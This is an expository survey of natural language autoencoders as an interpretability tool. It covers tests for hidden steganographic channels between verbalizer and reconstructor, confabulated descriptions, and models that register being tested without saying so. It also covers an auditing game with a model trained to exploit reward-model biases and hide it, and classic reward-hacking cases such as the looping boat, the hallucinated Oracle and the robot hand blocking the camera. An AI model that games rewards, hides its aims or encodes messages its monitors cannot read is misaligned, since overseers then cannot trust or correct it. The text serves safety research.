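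Chalnev recognised the same weakness in the objective. A text scores well if it puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original activation, even if it doesn't describe that activation. Because the reconstructor is an adapted copy of the target, a guess at the passage the target was processing scores well. Chalnev suggested trying a different kind of model as the reconstructor, but wasn't sure it would help.

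### Rewriting the text to look for a hidden channel

Chu and colleagues found CycleGAN's hidden signal by adding noise that left the visible map unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly rewrote the verbalizer's texts in ways that should preserve the meaning, gave the rewrites to the reconstructor and measured how far FVE fell. If the choice of synonyms or the order of paragraphs encoded hidden information, rewriting would destroy it and FVE would drop sharply.

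Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops in reconstruction quality, and the drops didn't grow during training. Translation is the most demanding test because it replaces nearly every word, so it would break a code based on particular English words or spellings. The small drop it caused is good evidence that the reconstructor mostly uses the texts' meaning.

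Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other compressed it into two or three sentences. The gap may also have widened late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that both rewrites remove information, so some drop in FVE is expected and isn't clear evidence of a hidden channel.

That is fair, but it also means these two tests can't rule one out. The coherence rewrite removed something the reconstructor was using, even though a reader would probably dismiss a contradiction as a mistake. The contradictions may have an innocent explanation. If the activation doesn't settle whether a passage comes from a textbook or a lecture, naming both might convey that uncertainty better than picking one.

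### Readable but badly written

The writing got steadily worse during training, which didn't surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, since they don't reward good writing. In one example from Bazzani and Mossing's version, the target's input was an announcement about a Korean language event that broke off after the words "raise awareness of". The last paragraph of the description lists "the awareness of", "promote the awareness of" and two longer variants without connecting them in a sentence. A person can work out what it means, but it reads like notes. Repeating a phrase in several forms may help the reconstructor identify the last few tokens, which would explain why training doesn't remove the repetition.

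Part of the decline seems to come from applying a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this because a few activations with unusual lengths were producing very large errors, but rescaling the activations later made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal experiments without it, training was slower and one measure of usefulness fell slightly. However, writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE, so verbalizers that reconstruct equally well can differ considerably in readability.

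Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that with enough optimisation pressure the training would probably degenerate into steganography despite the present safeguards, although they haven't seen this in their runs with the warm start. Their tests cover a limited amount of training, and FVE was still rising with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer runs would keep adding pressure.

### Tests by outsiders

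Anthropic released its training code and several trained autoencoders for open models, so others can repeat the tests. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that their website, Neuronpedia, would host two of these autoencoders, for Gemma and Llama models, and asked for reliable evaluations that aren't easy to game.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test for private codes so far, on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï predicted that an outsider's paraphrase would substantially damage the reconstruction, because networks that train together often develop arbitrary conventions. A related model that had taken no part in the joint training rewrote descriptions from 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured the damage as the angle between the reconstructions before and after paraphrasing,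 divided by the angle between the original reconstruction and one made from a different activation's description.

The prediction failed. The median paraphrase did only 2.1% damage. When choosing among 40 activations, the reconstructor picked the right one 91.7% of the time both before and after paraphrasing.

Shuffling the individual words did 15.2% damage. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the two networks share concerns word order more than word choice. But people also find shuffled English hard to follow, so shuffling could do much of this damage even if the networks shared no private convention.

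In 5% of cases, however, the paraphrase did more than 25% damage, even though a language model judge had found the meaning unchanged. Reading the texts didn't reveal which ones would fail. Denamganaï also compared the outsider's paraphrases with versions that replaced some of the original words with the verbalizer's own alternatives. For the same amount of rewording, the paraphrases did 7.3 percentage points more damage, even though the verbalizer's alternatives didn't have to preserve the meaning. This suggests that reconstruction works slightly better with the verbalizer's own wording, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.041) and comes from a single trained pair.

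### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A rewriting test can detect only codes that rewriting breaks. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the passage has a formal tone" whenever the target represents a user as dishonest, and the reconstructor has learned the connection. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention the formal tone, so the reconstructor could still recover the activation, but a person reading the text would not learn about the dishonesty.

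Rewriting the text could break a code used only for rare subjects without noticeably lowering FVE, because FVE is an average. If the code affected one activation in 1,000, and rewriting reduced the FVE for those activations from 0.7 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.0007. These rare cases may be the ones that matter most in a safety test.

The choice of rewriter also matters, because Denamganaï's rewriter and verbalizer both come from Qwen2.5-7B and may share associations from before the joint training. A paraphrase by such a model could preserve a signal that neither a person nor an unrelated model would detect. The MATS team mentions a known effect of this kind, subliminal learning. A language model prompted to prefer a certain animal also prefers certain numbers, and a second model that learns those numbers picks up the animal preference.

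Another experiment shows how little the reconstruction score, FVE, depends on the ordinary meaning of the text. Claude wrote example summaries that were related to each passage but false. After a warm start on these summaries, FVE was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 after a warm start on ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the two scores to almost the same level, 0.68 and 0.70. The version that started from false summaries still made almost only false claims, though most of the ordinary version's claims were also false.

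The team offers two explanations. The false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. This would be a code in the meaning of the text, and it could survive translation into French. Alternatively, the few true details may provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. In a side experiment, the team used only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. The quoted endings could therefore account for most of the score without any code.

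## Natural language autoencoders: whether a text that reconstructs is true and useful

A description can be in plain English, with no private code, and still be wrong about the model. Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders as a method that "does speak for itself—literally". In the more careful technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, giving less weight to individual claims and checking important findings by other methods. Their checks and later tests by outsiders suggest that the descriptions can lead to real discoveries even though most of the specific claims in them are false.

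### What the descriptions have revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew something that the activation should contain. The scores rose during training, but some of the gains were small. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The researchers point out that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The results show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but they don't show that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the transcript would miss.

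A case from an audit is more persuasive. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to entirely English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies, and they later found examples. Anyone with access to the training data can check this finding without trusting the autoencoder.

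They also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its responses. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

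### Editing a description to change the model

If a description is right about what a model is planning, changing the description should make it possible to change the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot. They took the description of the activation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". The reconstructor R turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

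Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then added this direction to the model's own activation h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

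The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt and steered the model in the resulting direction. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did, although the edit didn't specify which number to choose.

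Both experiments show that the words in a description can correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour. But they cover only one couplet and one artificial prompt, and the second result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the behaviour doesn't seem to appear on Anthropic's public interface.

### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator find a hidden aim. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models that score replies during training share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Another language model acted as the investigator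 and succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned components, didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mainly helped investigators connect a strange behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of strange behaviours they found. When investigators could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and adding the natural language autoencoder didn't help.

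The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the target, so its parameters already held information about the fictional study. It could have used that information to mention reward-model biases without finding them in the activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because autoencoders trained on a later layer of the target didn't mention reward models. The source of the hint hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden aim, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

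### False claims about the input

Confabulation means making fluent claims that have no basis in the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such claims are easy to check against the passage. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the MATS team reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

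They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In smaller models it seems to rise. In the MATS team's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of accurate claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained the system on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction score (FVE) rose. By the end of training, the source text either contradicted or didn't support 78% to 84% of the claims. For the four autoencoders Anthropic released, the range was 76% to 93%. These figures may overstate the share of false claims, because a true remark about the model's internal state would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

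The same descriptions were nevertheless informative. A language model that read only a description from one of the released autoencoders could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. Lek and colleagues also compared each description with one of a closely related text that called for a different answer. They measured

log [ p(correct answer | right description) / p(correct answer | related description) ]

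A value of 1 means the right description makes the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. The average was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps, so the descriptions were distinguishing between similar texts and not just naming the topic.

One example suggests how a description can be both false and informative. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reconstructor can infer from them that the text gives someone's real name and that the surname ends in something like "-zell".

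### Why training doesn't remove false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected reconstruction to discourage confabulation, since a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. They tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error changed. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences appeared on average but were unreliable for individual texts, so the change in error is only a weak signal of whether a claim is false.

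Šekrst and Geld interpret this as a preference for claims that are close to the subject, whether or not they are true. True claims do best because they are usually the closest. On this reading, naming the wrong Korean king still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, so training doesn't remove the name unless the verbalizer has something more useful to put in its place. This fits the Jonn Hart example and the fact that confabulation did not decline.

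Denamganaï tested more directly whether reconstruction favors true descriptions, using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closest in direction to the original won. The verbalizer's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against versions of itself in which another language model had changed one claim to something absent from the conversation. That result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, given 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

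Two texts that differ in one claim share nearly all their words, so the reconstructor produces almost the same activation from both. The training loss compares each reconstruction only with its own target, so it does not require the reconstructor to separate the two texts.

However, the experiment has a serious weakness because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of this autoencoder's claims lacked support in the source text, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result still shows that the reconstruction score is a poor guide for choosing between two similar descriptions, but it is weaker evidence of how true claims score.

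### Copied text and text inversion

A verbalizer can also raise its score by copying the passage given to the target. Copied text is accurate, but an auditor learns nothing from it because they already have the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. Descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, so they can't include longer passages in full, but the researchers think more training could make copying worse.

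Bazzani and Mossing saw more copying when they gave the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its longest exact quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the one-token version. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. This supports the MATS team's suggestion that a few quoted words can account for most of the score. Bazzani and Mossing's other evaluations didn't show that the extra copying had made the descriptions less useful.

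Researchers have studied a similar problem in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls it text inversion. The oracle works out which words were near the activation and paraphrases them, so it seems to describe the model's thinking when it is only describing the text. The paper tested released oracles on three tasks where this can't help:

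- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it
- telling whether a model's reasoning was an excuse for agreeing with the user, when the reasoning didn't mention the user
- identifying what confused a model about a logic puzzle with missing information

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic problems they gave the same few numbers whatever the question. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that someone had slightly steered the model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and made the oracles more pleasant to use, but only marginally more capable.

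Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers rather than from reconstruction, so these results don't carry over directly to natural language autoencoders. But the same doubt applies to tests of whether a verbalizer can reveal a model's internal reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 4,913 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and told it to answer immediately, so any working had to happen inside the model. The verbalizer wrote five descriptions of the activation just before the answer, and passed if a judge found a plausible method in at least one. A verbalizer that recognised the type of problem could name a suitable formula without finding any evidence that the model used it. A stricter test would check whether another language model, given only the problem, could write equally convincing descriptions.

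Another of their tests offers better evidence that the descriptions go beyond the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a piece of prose. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the document. The activations apparently held information that Qwen didn't fully use when answering from the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the descriptions might have helped a stronger model less.

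### Higher scores and less useful text

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked how useful the descriptions were as reinforcement learning progressed. They trained four versions of the system on Qwen3-8B, three times each, for 500 steps. One version followed Anthropic's method, and the others added activations from further layers or positions. Results on all the evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 steps, then diverged.

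| Evaluation | What the description has to reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word the model has learned not to say | Rose for most of training |
| Steering | A concept that researchers added to the activations | Rose for most of training |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| Blog author's age | The author's age group | Little change |
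| MATH | A plausible method for solving the problem | Fell |
| Historical period | When an author wrote a piece of prose | Fell |

The reconstruction reward rose throughout, even while the MATH and historical-period scores fell. Someone watching only the reward would have concluded that the descriptions were still improving at everything.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, each for a different pattern. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may not contain the information. The hint evaluation requires predicting what the model would have answered without the hint, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no better predictions of a model's response to an edited prompt than the transcript alone. The age of a blog post's author may be hard to infer from the text, since even Claude Opus 4.8 was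 much worse at inferring age than the other two attributes.

Where scores fell, the information may be in the activations but contribute too little to reconstruction for the verbalizer to keep reporting it. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a remark about the historical period takes up space that the verbalizer could use to quote the last few words. As training continues, details that help the reconstructor more replace those that help it less, even if an auditor would prefer the ones that were dropped. Where scores kept rising, the verbalizer may still be learning to report information that increases the reward.

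The second explanation, competition for space, matters most for reconstruction checks, and the timing supports it. The descriptions revealed the historical period better at step 100 than at step 500, so the later decline can't be due to a lack of information in the activations. But Bazzani and Mossing didn't establish that competition for space is the cause. Writing quality also declined in Anthropic's training runs, and a judge may have found it harder to recognise a method or a period in badly written text. Training with a longer length limit would help distinguish these two possible causes.

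### A judge that rewards true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage, four possible continuations and the descriptions, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The total reward became

r + 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

where r is the reconstruction reward. The factor 0.0213 is small because differences in r are also small, and it makes the judge responsible for about half the variation in the total. When they added the judge for only 50 steps after the normal training, the descriptions became substantially more accurate. The one clear cost was that the verbalizer got worse at reporting concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

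That drawback may come from what the judge can check. A concept added to the activations doesn't appear in the passage, so a judge that compares descriptions with the passage would treat a correct report of it as an error. The judge's instructions also gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't verify them. The reward therefore favours accuracy about the text, even though the tool is meant to reveal what isn't in it.

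An earlier attempt used the judge throughout training, and the descriptions became vague and hedged. For the announcement about a Korean language event, which mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer invented a Berkeley student organisation and a club at Loyola Chicago. The version trained with the judge described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but tells the reader little. This vagueness appeared even though the judge's instructions, at least in their final version, gave almost no credit to vague statements. When the judge was used for only 50 steps, vagueness rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

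Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reconstruction reward itself. When all activations have length 1, the lowest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The four directions average to zero, so the best possible loss is 2. A text that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero and the loss is still 2. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

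In Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right" and lowers the error. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of false claims and writing faults. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording, because it, too, measures how well the text predicts an activation without comparing the text with the source.

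### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction can't solve the problem, because finding a state and explaining it are different tasks. They imagine a description with two parts: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can already produce the right activation from the first part, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

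They contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed this way. A reconstruction score doesn't test an explanation like this, because it doesn't depend on what the model does next.

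The steering results seem to contradict this argument. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanatory part of a description changed both the reconstructed activation and the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different activation, which shows that the word refers to some state of the model. The model's changed behaviour, not the reconstruction score, showed what that state does. They add that the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about the reward, and that the model may have responded as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised.

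Their reply successfully defends the main point, since the evidence in both steering experiments came from watching the model. But they go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to the explanatory part. They concede elsewhere that explanatory words can change the reconstruction, and such words did change it in the reward experiment. "Softening bad news" and "estimating social class" would probably also lead to different activations, and the true explanation might well score higher. How often a false explanation scores as well as a true one is an empirical question that the deletion test and Denamganaï's comparisons don't answer, because both deal only with claims about the input.

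The argument is strongest for evaluation awareness. More realistic prompts led to fewer mentions of testing, which suggests that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. The state is labeled a suspicion of being tested in the descriptions, but the experiments don't check that interpretation.

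One proposed remedy is to edit the explanatory part of a description and reconstruct the activation from both versions. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the score doesn't support the explanation, and an auditor should mark it as unverified. If it changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. This test would take little enough effort to apply to a sample of descriptions in every audit. It would catch explanations that make no difference to the reconstruction or lead to wrong predictions, but it couldn't distinguish a belief from a representation of the instructions, because both would respond to the same steering.

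## Reward hacking in games, reward models and coding tasks

A system can raise its reconstruction score without doing what its designers wanted, and the same is true of scores based on game points, human approval and software tests. These other cases are useful for comparison because researchers could often observe the intended result directly. In one experiment, they measured how far the proxy score diverged from that result during training.

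### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a test of reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats round a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players did.

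The system hadn't failed to find the best strategy. According to the post, a boat that completes the course in the normal way can't score as much. DeepMind (2020), another AI company, explains the points as a shaping reward, which pays for steps along the way so that a hard task becomes easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In its simplest form, a reward of that kind gives every position s a value Φ(s) and pays

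Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. A boat that returns to where it started has then gained and lost equal amounts, so going in circles earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid again on every lap.

With CycleGAN, a mirrored street map scores the same as the correct one, so a few correct pairs can be enough to teach the model which to produce. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scores higher than racing, so even a boat that started out racing properly could learn to circle if it were trained further on the score. The designer has to change the reward or the course. OpenAI suggested learning from human players or adding human feedback, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough, but its post doesn't include a test of either.

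### A goal that appears in a hallucination

The boat race is one of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, the collection that also describes CycleGAN's hidden signal. Dharna and colleagues published it in August 2026 as a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by varying them and keeping the best. The accounts cover the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, told by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, blog posts and interviews. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, because they wanted cases that surprised people working on something else.

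Klissarov and colleagues trained a system to find the Oracle, a character in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. The Oracle is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels, and a player has to fight, plan and manage supplies to get that far. To encourage the system to explore, the researchers added a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The system then succeeded in 40% of games, on a task where earlier methods had often failed.

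The player spent all its time on the first level of NetHack, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating a yellow mold causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The software recorded a success whenever the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, even if the player was hallucinating.

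Earlier systems trained with the same software hadn't found this loophole. The researchers suspect that their system found it because it explored more of the game and came across rarer rules. If they are right, a check that works against weaker systems can fail against a stronger one. Natural language autoencoders could have the same problem, since the evidence that their texts survive paraphrasing comes from training runs of limited length.

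Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour of this kind is common in modern AI. The accounts they collected come from a variety of fields, which supports this conclusion, but they chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often training goes wrong.

### The robot hand

If a written score is faulty, people can judge the behaviour themselves. In a method OpenAI and DeepMind tried, a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal, and the system learned from these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

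The post also describes a system that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand but learned to place the hand between the object and the camera instead. The people judging saw only one camera angle, from which the hand appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. They write that this fixed the problem, but they give no success rates.

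OpenAI describes this as a policy that tricks the evaluators. As with CycleGAN, training can produce this result without any plan to deceive. People chose clips that looked like a grasp, and covering an object is easier than picking it up. The white lines helped the judges tell a real grasp from an apparent one. It was easy to decide what to add because everyone knows what holding an object involves, but nobody has a comparable standard for the correct description of a language model's activation.

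### Turning preferences into a score

People can't watch everything a system does in thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the technical paper on the same method, therefore trained a second network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the reward. This network is called a reward model. It gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to S₁ for one clip and S₂ for another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

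P = exp(S₁) / ( exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) )

With S₁ = 2 and S₂ = 1, the probability that the person chooses the first clip is about 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Bahng and colleagues also used this loss for captions. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how likely each is to win.

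People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. For the rest, the reward model had to rate clips that nobody had compared, and its errors could misdirect training. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons in this test, so human error can't have been the cause. The reward model had learned only part of what winning involves, because its examples came from the system's early play.

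Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented such failures by giving the reward model new judgements from outside the system. CycleGAN and natural language autoencoders also update the network that evaluates outputs, but this doesn't protect them in the same way, because the reconstructor's new examples come from the network it evaluates. It can therefore learn to decode a private code as easily as English.

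### When a higher score makes answers worse

AI companies train chatbots the same way, except that people compare two answers to a question instead of two clips. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of taking this training too far.

The experiment needed a true reward to compare with the proxy, and collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters therefore replaced the human judges, and its score was defined as the true reward. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on these choices and served as the proxies.

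The researchers optimised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[ log( π(z) / π₀(z) ) ]

Here π(z) is the probability of an answer z after optimisation, π₀(z) is its probability under the starting model, and E averages over answers written after optimisation. The KL penalty in a natural language autoencoder applies to the same quantity. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The formulas below use d = √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance.

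As d grew, the true reward first rose and then fell, even though the proxy's score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, the results fit

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the true reward rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start to fall sooner.

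Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.1. With best-of-n sampling, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 2.1 at d = 7, and reaches zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's. For any a and b, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and reaches zero at twice that distance. In practice, reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, while Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000.

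The reinforcement learning formula turns down more gradually. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and reaches zero when d is about 12.2. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The same d can reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a given improvement, partly because many changes to a model's answers don't affect the reward. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly different peak, with a higher true reward.

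The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still fitted. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, so a developer who has only the proxy can't find the turning point from its curve.

### What delays the decline

Larger reward models and more comparisons showing the gold model's preferences both led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the true reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

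A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But both reached their highest true reward at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same for both.

Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. The effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

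If the same is true of natural language autoencoders, the KL penalty mainly slows the drift away from readable English and wouldn't make the text more reliable at a given distance from the warm start. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao's reward models stayed fixed while the language model trained, whereas a reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It comes from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they probably share some errors. An answer that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so people's opinion of the answers could start to fall before the gold model's score does.

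True reward can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, and used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the general pattern of rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

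### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

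σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question.

The formula sets two limits on the gain, and the lower one applies. The first is √(2K), in units of σ, because a model that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its information is. This matches Gao's finding that the true reward at first grows roughly in proportion to d. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this theory, give no information about any others, so a system can do no better than the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

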